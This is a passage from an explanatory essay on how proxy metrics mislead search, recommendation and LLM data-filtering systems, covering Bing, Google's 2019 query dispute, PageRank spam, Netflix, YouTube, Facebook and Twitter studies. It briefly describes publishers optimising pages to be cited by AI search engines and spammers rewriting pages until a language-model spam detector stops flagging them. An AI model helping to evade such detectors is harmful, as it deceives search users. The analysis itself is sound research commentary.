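where n is the number of users and CV is the standard deviation of the metric divided by its mean. For most metrics, a longer experiment brings in more users and narrows the interval. For sessions per user, CV grows almost as fast as √n does, probably because the gap between frequent and occasional users widens as the days pass. Over 31 days at Bing, the ratio changed by less than 10%. Running the test for longer therefore adds almost no precision. The company has to put more users into the experiment each day instead, and about four times as many to halve the interval.

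Clicks respond quickly, but they can mislead even when users' behaviour hasn't changed. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra code slowed Bing slightly after each click, and clicks appeared to go up. The browser normally reports a click by sending a small request as the user leaves the page, and some browsers often cancel that request. The delay gave more requests time to get through, so Bing recorded clicks it would otherwise have missed.

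### Query growth as a goal at Google

In 2019, Google executives argued about whether to make query growth a goal. Their emails became public in 2023 as exhibits in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about the company's search business.

On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler, an executive in Google's ads group, declared a "code yellow", the company's term for an urgent problem, because search revenue was likely to end the quarter well behind forecast. *Search revenue code yellow*, which contains emails by Fisher and Dischler, gives three causes, including query growth far below forecast, particularly on desktop computers. Google reassigned engineers from its search and Chrome browser teams to find out why queries had slowed, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023).

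The leaders of the search team were already discussing a proposed company goal of raising commercial queries by 2% that year. *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, Fox and Thakur, 2023), an email thread from the same week, sets out both sides. Shashi Thakur, who led much of search engineering, compared search to a shopping mall where each store is a task, each product a shopper looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. The search team wanted people to visit the mall often and finish quickly in each store, which could mean looking at fewer products per visit. He expected this to reduce queries in the short term but eventually bring more visits and more queries.

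Nick Fox, the head of product for search, thought the team could still adopt a query goal. He suggested counting only changes that were meant to raise queries and that looked good on other metrics, such as a feature that helps people return to an earlier shopping task. Changes that reduced queries by making tasks quicker wouldn't count against the goal. Thakur replied that the two kinds of change worked against each other in the same product, for the same users. Fox's proposal would still have rewarded teams only for changes that raised queries.

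The number was removed from the company-wide goals, but for an unrelated reason. A colleague feared that a leak would create expectations among investors. Ben Gomes, the head of search, wrote that it was good to aspire to more queries and more users, but that his team was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate lost queries but not lost revenue.

The code yellow ended after seven weeks. Prabhakar Raghavan, then in charge of ads, emailed Gomes that revenue had recovered but queries had not, and that the year's plan would need "drastic steps on the query side" (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Gomes drafted an annoyed reply, writing that Google could easily raise queries for a while in ways that were bad for users. His examples were turning off spelling correction, turning off ranking improvements and putting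 suggested refinements all over the page (Goodwin, *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was ‘too involved with ads’*).

Gomes also claimed that queries would have "a subtly bad effect as a launch metric" even if everyone agreed not to do such things. A launch metric helps decide which changes to release. If a company tests hundreds of changes and favours those that increase queries, it will probably release some that do so by unintentionally making search a little less efficient. The Bing bug shows that worse search can increase queries, although a typical change would have a far smaller effect.

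Google called Gomes as a defence witness. He testified that he had written the draft in a moment of annoyance, didn't believe he had sent it, and had listed things Google "would never do". He said that the ads team wanted to keep users for the long term as much as the search team did. He also said that Google couldn't increase queries directly except by doing a better job. This is hard to reconcile with his draft unless he meant that Google had no other acceptable way to increase them.

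He and Raghavan later settled on a different metric, "semantic user needs", which groups similar queries from one visit. A person who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two queries but has one need. If she then looks for a restaurant, that is a second need. The number of needs can therefore rise while the number of queries falls. This metric is close to the tasks per user that Bing wanted. However, it depends on software to group the queries correctly, and it counts a need even when the search fails. Separately, Google set its 2019 commercial goal as growth in commercial visits.

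The pressure for more queries continued after the code yellow. In a May 2019 email, which Google (2023) produced for the case, Dischler asked for quick changes "that we know will increase queries". He suggested leaving more space around the search box on Chrome's new-tab page to make search more prominent, and also asked about quick changes to ranking. Unlike extra space around a search box, a ranking change chosen because it raises queries might make the results worse.

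Some commentators drew stronger conclusions. Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse* treats the decline of search as a fact that the documents explain, while Search Engine Journal's *Emails Show Google Search & Ad Execs Working Together* refers to "schemes" for increasing ad revenue. The emails show that ads executives pressed for more queries and that Gomes, then head of search, thought the number of queries was a bad measure of his product. They contain no measurements showing that results got worse, and no evidence that Google turned off spelling correction or did anything else on Gomes's list. Raghavan took over as head of search in 2020, a little over a year after the dispute, but the timing doesn't establish why he replaced Gomes or what happened to quality afterwards.

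### Do better offline scores help people search?

Researchers call nDCG and similar metrics offline metrics because computing them requires no live users. Early studies of whether people search better with higher-scoring systems had discouraging results.

In 2000 William Hersh and colleagues published an experiment comparing two search systems, one of which had scored clearly higher on test collections. People were asked to find as many different answers to a question as they could, and those who used the higher-scoring system did not do significantly better. In 2006 Andrew Turpin and Falk Scholer had people use ranked lists with a mean average precision of between 55% and 95%. The better lists did not help them find a relevant document any faster. Turpin and Scholer did report a weak correlation between mean average precision and the number of relevant documents people found, though Thomas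 and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on validity, cite the study as showing none.

People can make up for a mediocre ranking by skipping bad results. Suppose the first relevant result moves from rank 1 to rank 3, and reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.33. A searcher who takes three seconds to dismiss each bad result loses six seconds. Reading the right page and deciding that it answers her question may take a minute or more, and that time varies so much between people that a six-second difference would be hard to detect.

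Thomas and colleagues cite several later laboratory studies that found broadly good correlations between standard offline metrics and people's own assessments, including their satisfaction. These findings are compatible with the earlier work, because someone may dislike having to skip two bad results and still finish the task in about the same time. Mean average precision, which depends on the ranks of all the relevant documents, was also an odd choice for predicting how quickly a person finds one. On balance, a higher offline score is a reasonable sign that searchers will be more satisfied, but a poor guide to how much faster or better they will complete a task.

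Scores can also fall while search improves. In *What Matters in a Measure*, Thomas and colleagues report that people try harder queries as they gain confidence in a search engine. Suppose an engine scores 0.9 on easy queries and 0.5 on hard ones, and that 10% of queries are hard. Its average is 0.86. It then improves to 0.92 and 0.6, and people respond by trying more hard queries, which now make up 30% of the total. The average drops to 0.82, although the engine is better at both kinds. Scoring a fixed set of queries would avoid this, but over time the set would become less like what people search for.

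The early Web Track at TREC missed an improvement for a different reason. Links between pages are extremely useful in web search, but several teams that tried using them to rank pages concluded that they didn't help and probably made results worse. Thomas and colleagues explain that the track's tasks and definition of relevance were unlike real web use at the time. The assessors judged whether a page was about a topic, and the words on a page are good evidence of that. But many people searching the web want one particular site, such as an airline's home page. Thousands of pages may contain the airline's name, but links labelled with that name mostly lead to the right one. When TREC later added a home-page-finding task, link text proved valuable.

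The metric was a poor one for web search from the start, so this could happen without anyone gaming the score. A company that relied on the metric would have discarded one of its best signals.

Bing had a similar problem with its own labels. In July 2011, its human ratings for the query "mahjong" favoured the Wikipedia article over a site where people could play the game, but searchers overwhelmingly clicked on the game. The raters had followed their guidelines, which favoured reliable and well-known sources. By then teams at Microsoft, up to board level, were committed to nDCG based on such ratings. Thomas and colleagues say that such cases were fairly easy to find, and that the hard part was getting people to accept a lower score on the metric that mattered most.

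Clicks were the better guide for "mahjong", but we can't use them to settle every disagreement. People may click on a result because its title contains the words they typed. If a relevance metric also favours such titles, it will agree with the clicks even when the page is useless.

### Publishers who write for the ranking

In all of these cases, the web pages stayed the same whichever metric the company or researchers chose. When publishers change their pages to suit the ranking, adversarial Goodhart also arises.

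Google's early success owed much to PageRank, a formula that Sergey Brin and Larry Page described in 1998. It treats a link as a recommendation, and gives more weight to recommendations from pages that score highly themselves. On a web of N pages, the score of page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q),

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is usually 0.85. A page with no incoming links gets the minimum score, 0.15/N.

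This formula is easy to exploit. Suppose a publisher creates k new pages, and each contains a single link, to page p. Every new page has the minimum score and passes 85% of it on. If nobody else links to p, its score becomes

PR(p) = (0.15/N) × (1 + 0.85k).

With 100 new pages, p scores 86 times the minimum, although nothing on it has changed and no independent person has recommended it. Publishers built networks of such pages, bought links from established sites and posted links in the comments on other people's blogs. The big search engines responded in 2005 by supporting a "nofollow" tag that lets sites mark links they don't vouch for. Google's Penguin update in 2012 lowered the ranking of sites that had acquired links artificially.

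Links had been good evidence of quality because people made them for their readers. Once links also brought traffic from Google, some people made them to get that traffic, and the average link became weaker evidence of quality. This fits Goodhart's law more closely than the Web Track does, because links were a good signal until people began to exploit them.

Changing a site to rank higher can also help its users. Gomes told the court that when people began searching on phones, Google encouraged websites to make their pages load quickly and work on small screens, and slightly boosted the ranking of those that did. A publisher who wanted only the boost still had to give visitors a faster page. Rewarding publishers works well when helping users is the easiest way to earn the reward, which wasn't the case with links because publishers could fake them.

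AI search engines, which write an answer from several pages and cite them, give publishers a new target. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues reported in *GEO* (2024) that changes such as adding quotations and statistics could make a page up to 40% more visible in the answers. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues tested such methods on a wider range of subjects and found that most had little effect and often made a page's position worse. Getting the page placed higher among the documents given to the language model, which is the aim of ordinary search optimisation, worked considerably better. The gains also shrank as more publishers used the same methods, since they were competing for space in the same answer.

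This suggests that, for now, rewriting a page to appeal to the language model is less effective than the earlier paper implied. AI search may still be vulnerable to manipulation, because both papers tested particular techniques, and publishers will keep whichever ones work. Greater visibility doesn't necessarily make the answer worse, since an added statistic may inform the reader if it is accurate and relevant, though it may mislead her if the publisher included it only to get cited.

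A company can correct its own misleading metric more easily than it can stop publishers from gaming one. Bing could solve its problem by judging experiments on sessions per user, because a bug doesn't adapt when the company changes its metric. Google could decide not to turn off spelling correction. But Google doesn't control whether millions of publishers sell links, and each time it closes one loophole, some of them will look for another.

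A/B tests also show little about how publishers will respond to a new ranking formula after its release. They exposed the problem with query counts at Bing because one group of users saw the bug and the other didn't. But when a search engine tests a formula on 1% of its users for two weeks, publishers have little reason to change their pages, and any changes they do make appear to both groups.

Openness also has different effects in the two cases. Gomes could object to query growth because he knew exactly what the proposed goal would count. Giving publishers the same detail about a ranking formula would help honest ones improve their pages, but would also show spammers what to imitate. In the experience of Thomas and colleagues, language models are good at detecting spam, which should help search engines. But a spammer can use a language model too, and keep rewriting a page until the model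 no longer flags it.

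## Recommendation systems and engagement

A recommendation system picks films, videos or posts for people who haven't typed a query, so nobody can judge its results by how well they match one. Its builders can learn what people want either by asking them, through ratings and surveys, or by recording engagement, which is anything a person does with an item, such as clicking, watching, liking or commenting. An item is useful here if the person is glad, on reflection, to have spent time on it. People can misreport whether an item was useful to them, and they can engage with items that weren't.

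Netflix first based its recommendations on users' ratings and later gave more weight to what they watched. YouTube started with clicks and later added surveys. Facebook and Twitter ranked posts mainly by predicted engagement, and researchers inside and outside the companies measured some of the effects.

### Netflix and the rating prize

In 2006, when Netflix still rented DVDs by post, it offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own system. It measured accuracy by root mean squared error,

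RMSE = √(average of (predicted stars − actual stars)²),

so a lower score was better. Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* describes some precautions that made overfitting difficult. Netflix kept 2.8 million ratings secret, split them at random into two sets without telling contestants which ratings were in which, and let each team submit predictions only once a day.

A team won the Netflix Prize in 2009 with a blend of hundreds of models, but Netflix never put the blend into service. The company explained that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering effort (quoted in FlowingData, 2012). *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that Netflix still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings. But by then the company no longer treated rating error as the main thing to improve.

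One problem is that RMSE counts every error equally, while a recommender mainly needs to get the top of the list right. Suppose a member would give three films 5, 4 and 3 stars. A system that predicts 4.4, 3.4 and 2.4 has an RMSE of 0.6 but puts the films in the right order. A system that predicts 4.4, 4.5 and 3.0 has a better RMSE of 0.45 but recommends the wrong film first.

Netflix could also calculate the error only for films people had rated. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, in *Deep learning for recommender systems*, point out that such data are not a random sample of everything on offer. A system may predict ratings well for films people chose to watch and still be bad at predicting what they would choose next.

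Even a perfect prediction of a Netflix customer's star ratings would not have predicted what they watched. In Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017), Netflix vice president Todd Yellin illustrates the difference between ratings and viewing with a customer who gives five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. When Netflix was a DVD business, a rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a disc. Once it streamed films, it could see what people played, when they stopped watching, and which recommendations they ignored.

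Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down in 2017. In a test the year before, thumbs had drawn 200% more ratings than stars, according to Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*. The two kinds of rating also have slightly different meanings. A thumbs-up signals that the member wants similar suggestions, as Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains, while a star rating is more like a review.

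### Netflix's new goal

Netflix came to judge its algorithms by retention, the share of members who keep their subscriptions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that this comes close to measuring value to members, because they pay every month and can easily cancel. But retention is hard to change, and if about half the members in a test stay, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 2 million members in each group. Netflix therefore also measures hours of viewing, which correlate strongly with retention, in tests that typically last two to six months.

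These tests sometimes contradicted people's sense of relevance. Netflix compared two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. The list that leaned more towards popular titles did better than the one that looked more relevant, which included the original British series.

Hours of viewing are also a flawed measure. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that many changes increased viewing without detectably affecting retention, and that some only drew viewing away from other parts of the service. One good suggestion may lead to 60 hours of television or to a two-hour film, so counting hours overvalues long series, while counting new titles instead overvalues films.

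Netflix tests most ideas on old viewing records before testing them on members, using metrics such as reciprocal rank and recall. This assumes that members would have watched the same things whatever the system had recommended, which puts very different algorithms at a disadvantage. Steck and colleagues found that even very large gains on old records did not always carry over to tests with members. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes a study in which Netflix's recommender, after years of such work, outperformed a system similar to the Netflix Prize winner and led people to watch a wider variety of titles.

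Rating error was a poor proxy for this job from the start, at least once people were streaming, so the prize is not a clear case of Goodhart's law. It's less clear that viewing shows what people really want. Yellin's customer may prefer a comedy after work and be content with it. He may also wish he watched more documentaries, in which case his star ratings were a better record of what he wanted.

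### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team's main goal was to increase video views. Business Insider reports that engineers used a machine-learning system to maximise clicks and that views rose sharply. The team then noticed that people were hopping from video to video.

Misleading thumbnails were part of the cause. Goodrow told WNYC Studios about videos with thumbnails that showed a boxer being knocked out, but that contained only someone talking about the fight. A viewer looking for the fight might click on four of these before finding it, which gave YouTube five views instead of one. The number of views rose when viewers failed to find what they wanted, much as Bing's query count rose when a bug made searching harder.

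In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendation system, while total watch time rose. Neither change shows whether viewers were better off, and watch time had itself become the target. Retention is better evidence, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites YouTube's report that retention increased in the long run.

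Watch time was a clear improvement on clicks, since a deceptive thumbnail adds little watch time if viewers leave within seconds. It was also harder to game. Some video makers tried shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others tried lengthening them to collect more minutes. In a 2012 statement, YouTube told them that neither approach was reliable, because it was optimising the length of the whole viewing session.

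In the same statement, YouTube reasoned that if people watched more YouTube, they were happier with what they had found. The company was more cautious nine years later, when Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or improving his cooking. He added that YouTube didn't want people to regret what they watched.

### Watching more than one wants to

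Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model that kind of regret mathematically. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

In the model, each person has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's preferences count as the real ones. Three quantities describe the content:

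- v is the average value of an item to the considered side, while it is still interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered side wants to continue.
- p is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive side into watching another. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time.

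A session has two phases. The considered side stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that, the person would like to leave but can't until an item fails to tempt the impulsive side. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W and brings nothing. The expected length of a session is therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and its expected net value is

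S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, the person stays away, and both T and S are zero.

Suppose W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that the considered side wants five items on average. The platform can recommend tutorials or short clips:

| Content | Value per item (v) | Moreishness (p) | Items watched (T) | Net value (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 2.0 | 0.20 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
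| Clips | 1.5 | 0.60 | 6.50 | 1.00 |
| More tempting clips | 1.5 | 0.70 | 7.33 | 0.17 |
| Still more tempting clips | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a video platform can show clips or tutorials, and the clips are less valuable to viewers but keep them watching longer. A platform that optimized for session length would choose the clips and then make them more tempting. Sessions would get longer until people suddenly stopped visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts people to keep watching) changes, the longest possible session is worth nothing to the viewer.

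The outcome is less bad if tempting content is also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + p. Raising p from 0 to 0.55 lengthens the session from 5 items to 6.2 and increases its net value from 2.5 to 4.0. Raising p further, to 0.87, lengthens the session to 11.7 items but cuts its net value to 0.2. This is over-optimisation, because session length is a good guide to value only over the first part of the range.

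Even a platform that only wants to make people happy can't tell from session length alone which part of the range it is in. Retention gives a partial warning. In the model, a viewer returns whenever the net value is above zero, so she returns as reliably for 0.17 as for 4.75. But real people have different alternatives, and some would quit as the value fell, so a real platform should lose some viewers before everyone leaves.

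The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. The assumption that a user's considered judgment is always right is also open to question. Someone who laughs at clips for half an hour and later says she should have been studying Spanish may have enjoyed the clips more than she admits.

### Asking viewers what was worth their time

YouTube responded by asking viewers to rate, from one to five stars, videos they had watched. It counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Few people fill in surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. YouTube checks the predictions against survey responses it kept out of the training data. Fortune (2019) reports that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys as well as shares, likes and dislikes.

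Surveys measure something that watch time misses, but they do so imprecisely. Cunningham and colleagues' paper came out of a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Several participants said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. If that holds for YouTube's survey, most viewing will count as valued. One platform's model for predicting survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so it explained about 4% of their variation.

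Viewers can be satisfied with videos that misinform them. YouTube gives the example of people who are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and science, YouTube therefore also uses ratings by trained evaluators, which can override both engagement and survey responses.

The Mozilla Foundation says the evidence suggests that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. On its current help page, YouTube lists two goals, which are to help people find videos they want to watch and to support long-term viewer satisfaction. It names no target for watch time there. Neither statement settles whether engagement still comes first, and in its longer account YouTube doesn't report how much valued watch time has changed or how often the system prefers a satisfying video to one that would keep people watching longer.

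### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. Research had suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than such interaction, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that the company was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017 and a fear that people might eventually leave.

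Facebook scored posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook adjusted these points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The angry emoji earned the same 5 points as the other emoji reactions (Nieman Lab, 2021).

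The score did not distinguish congratulations from insults. Under these weights, and ignoring the adjustments, a baby photo with 300 likes and 10 warm comments gets 600 points, while a post that starts a quarrel, with 20 likes, 30 angry reactions and 40 long comments, gets 1,370.

By some measures the change worked. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Facebook staff concluded in internal memos that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

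Publishers and politicians had noticed what the score rewarded. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed was losing traffic, which gave him a motive to complain, but other people told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

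The survey evidence is more mixed than these complaints suggest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which Facebook kept some users on the old ranking. The new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In another comparison, covering 100,000 people, general well-being did not differ.

Both sets of results could be right. If publishers were writing angrier posts because of the new score, the tests would not have shown it, because both groups would see those posts. Tests of search engines have the same limitation, since both groups see the same web pages. Surveys repeated over time can show such a change, but they also reflect everything else that changed people's opinion of Facebook that year.

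Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and said that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. His point is fair, but employees had made a narrower complaint, that the score rewarded posts that were bad for users. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems.

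In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests had found that this reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other posts, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". A material drop in MSI (meaningful social interactions) was therefore reason enough to reject a change meant to help users, even though Zuckerberg had introduced the metric to improve their well-being.

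### Twitter's feed compared with two others

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users about the posts shown to them by an engagement-based ranking. The study ran for two weeks in February 2023 and recruited participants through an online site for paid tasks. Its final version appeared in 2025.

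The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, shown in random order. Because each participant judged both feeds, differences between people couldn't explain the results. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

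The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD) of the chronological feed's scores. As a rough guide, a difference of 0.24 SD would put the average tweet in the engagement feed above about 59% of tweets in the chronological one.

| Participants' judgement | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
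| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

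Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the ranking reflects people's behavior better than their stated preferences, especially in politics.

They then built a third feed from roughly the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, and readers felt happier.

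Partisanship fell almost entirely because readers saw fewer tweets from the other political side. They saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much towards the other. Their opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement ranking. Readers had mostly removed views they disliked and attacks on their own group, which makes a feed more pleasant but may also leave them more isolated.

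Ranking by stated preference showed people more of their own side, but this may depend on the small pool of tweets. With only about 20 to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't show people more of their own side. They cite a study of Facebook in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, so the effect may be particular to politics.

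Nobody used the third feed on Twitter, so the study can't show whether it would have made people visit more or less often. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to judge every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past.

### What engagement does reveal

Engagement still has some value as a signal. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and that those users spent less time on the platforms and were less likely to keep coming back. In a 2020 experiment, such a feed reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

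The fall in time spent is weak evidence, because engagement ranking optimizes for something very close to it. The fall in retention is better evidence, since returning the next week is a more deliberate choice than watching the next video. The chronological feeds also had more of some kinds of bad material, with posts from untrustworthy sources rising by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the normal rankings in these experiments used measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement alone.

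Two long experiments suggest that quality measures help retention even when they reduce engagement at first. In both cases, a decision based on the first two weeks would have been wrong. Facebook gave one group of users a ranking with fewer quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month, that group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than the others. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

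Workshop participants thought that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, were better signs that someone would come back than a quick like. The MSI weights followed the same logic, and daily use of Facebook did mostly improve. But people also put effort into arguments, and someone may return to Facebook every day to continue one while saying that her feed has got worse. So although retention is a better proxy for usefulness than clicks, it doesn't measure usefulness itself.

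Engagement seems to work better as a metric for some subjects than for others. YouTube says that clicks, watch time and likes work well for music and entertainment but not for news and science. Participants in the workshop found that popular posts were more often of low quality when they concerned politics or health, and in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish content that people consume on impulse, like crisps, from content like salad, for which a platform can safely maximise engagement.

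### Surveys in recent ranking systems

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking improved retention, although several platforms had told them that some survey models correlated with retention. Companies have since published more experiments.

In January 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* described a short-video platform that trained its ranking on answers to satisfaction questionnaires. In a seven-day test, both satisfaction and time in the app went up. The paper attributes this to lasting value rather than short-term optimisation. A week is too short to establish that, because the effects in Facebook's and YouTube's experiments changed direction after a month or more. The result does show that a platform can train its ranking on survey answers without losing engagement,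 at least at first.

Correcting errors in the signals can bring further gains, though small ones. For example, *DrEM* (2026) tested a method for handling noisy predictions of what users like by adding it to two existing ranking systems for seven days. One of the systems already used questionnaires.

| Change after adding the method | Ranking without questionnaires | Ranking with questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
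| Seven-day retention measure | +0.017% | +0.020% |
| Time in the app | +0.116% | +0.124% |
| Videos viewed | +0.691% | +0.117% |
| Likes | +0.625% | +0.048% |

Likes rose 13 times as much on the first system as on the second, but retention rose by almost the same amount on both. A team comparing the results by likes would have greatly overestimated the difference in retention. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which corrects for bias in satisfaction labels, also reports gains in retention and engagement on two such systems over seven days.

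*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which Meta asked people, straight after a video, how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it. The survey appeared at random, even after videos that people had skipped, and drew 63,708 responses in 18 countries. The answers predicted next-day return better than engagement did, and better than answers about whether the video had been worth the person's time. When Meta added a model of these answers to its ranking system, retention, engagement and content quality all improved over 14 days.

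This is probably the best published evidence that surveys can improve retention, but the question also brings the survey closer to what the company wants. Goodrow, up late watching random videos, could truthfully have said that he was very likely to come back, even though he might also have said that the videos hadn't been worth his time.

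## Filtering training text with a quality classifier

Developers of language models also have to pick documents out of a huge collection, in their case for training. Most of the text comes from web crawls such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a version with 240 trillion tokens. Much of it is spam, menus and garbled text, and few developers could afford to train on all of it anyway.

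A page is useful for training if it improves the model. Measuring that directly would mean training a new model for every selection of pages, so developers give each page a quality score and keep the highest-scoring pages.

### How a classifier scores a page

A quality classifier is a small, fast model trained to distinguish a trusted sample of text from ordinary web pages. It gives each new page a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the page is to belong to the trusted sample. Developers then treat this score as a measure of quality.

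OpenAI filtered the text for GPT-3 this way, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains. The trusted sample combined Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI kept a page if

random number > 1 − score,

where the random number came from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and now and then a large one. In the version OpenAI used, the number exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^−α, so a page with score s survives with probability (2 − s)^−α. A higher α makes the filter stricter, and OpenAI set it to 9.

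| Page's score | Chance of survival, α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 75% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 30% | 2.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.2% |

OpenAI added the random element so that a few pages unlike the trusted sample would get through. Most pages are unlike that sample. *The Pile* (2021), which used a similar classifier, reports that 59% of pages survived at α = 1 and only 6% at α = 9. A page with a score of 0 still has a 50% chance of surviving at α = 1, so an average of 59% means that most scores were low.

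### Gao's experiment

OpenAI reported that filtering helped GPT-3 predict other samples of text, but published no detailed analysis of how strict the filter should be. Leo Gao (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, using a classifier with OpenWebText2, a public imitation of WebText, as its trusted sample. He set α to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, which discarded between 41% and 93% of pages. He fed more raw pages into the stricter filters so that every training set came to 40 gigabytes.

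Gao trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on these sets and tested them on 13 tasks without further training. The tasks included predicting the last word of a passage from a novel (LAMBADA), reasoning about everyday objects (PIQA) and answering questions about medical abstracts (PubmedQA). As the filter got stricter, average accuracy rose and then fell, and accuracy on PubmedQA dropped suddenly. The best setting varied by task but was almost never the strictest.

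Scores on several tasks stayed near chance or were too noisy to show a trend, and Gao's error bars account for the limited number of test questions but not the variation between training runs. Still, most of the tasks with a clear trend showed the same rise and fall. Gao adds that OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its data for GPT-3, more than he did in any test. Over-filtering may therefore have hurt GPT-3, but OpenAI used a different classifier and trusted sample, so Gao's results can't establish that.

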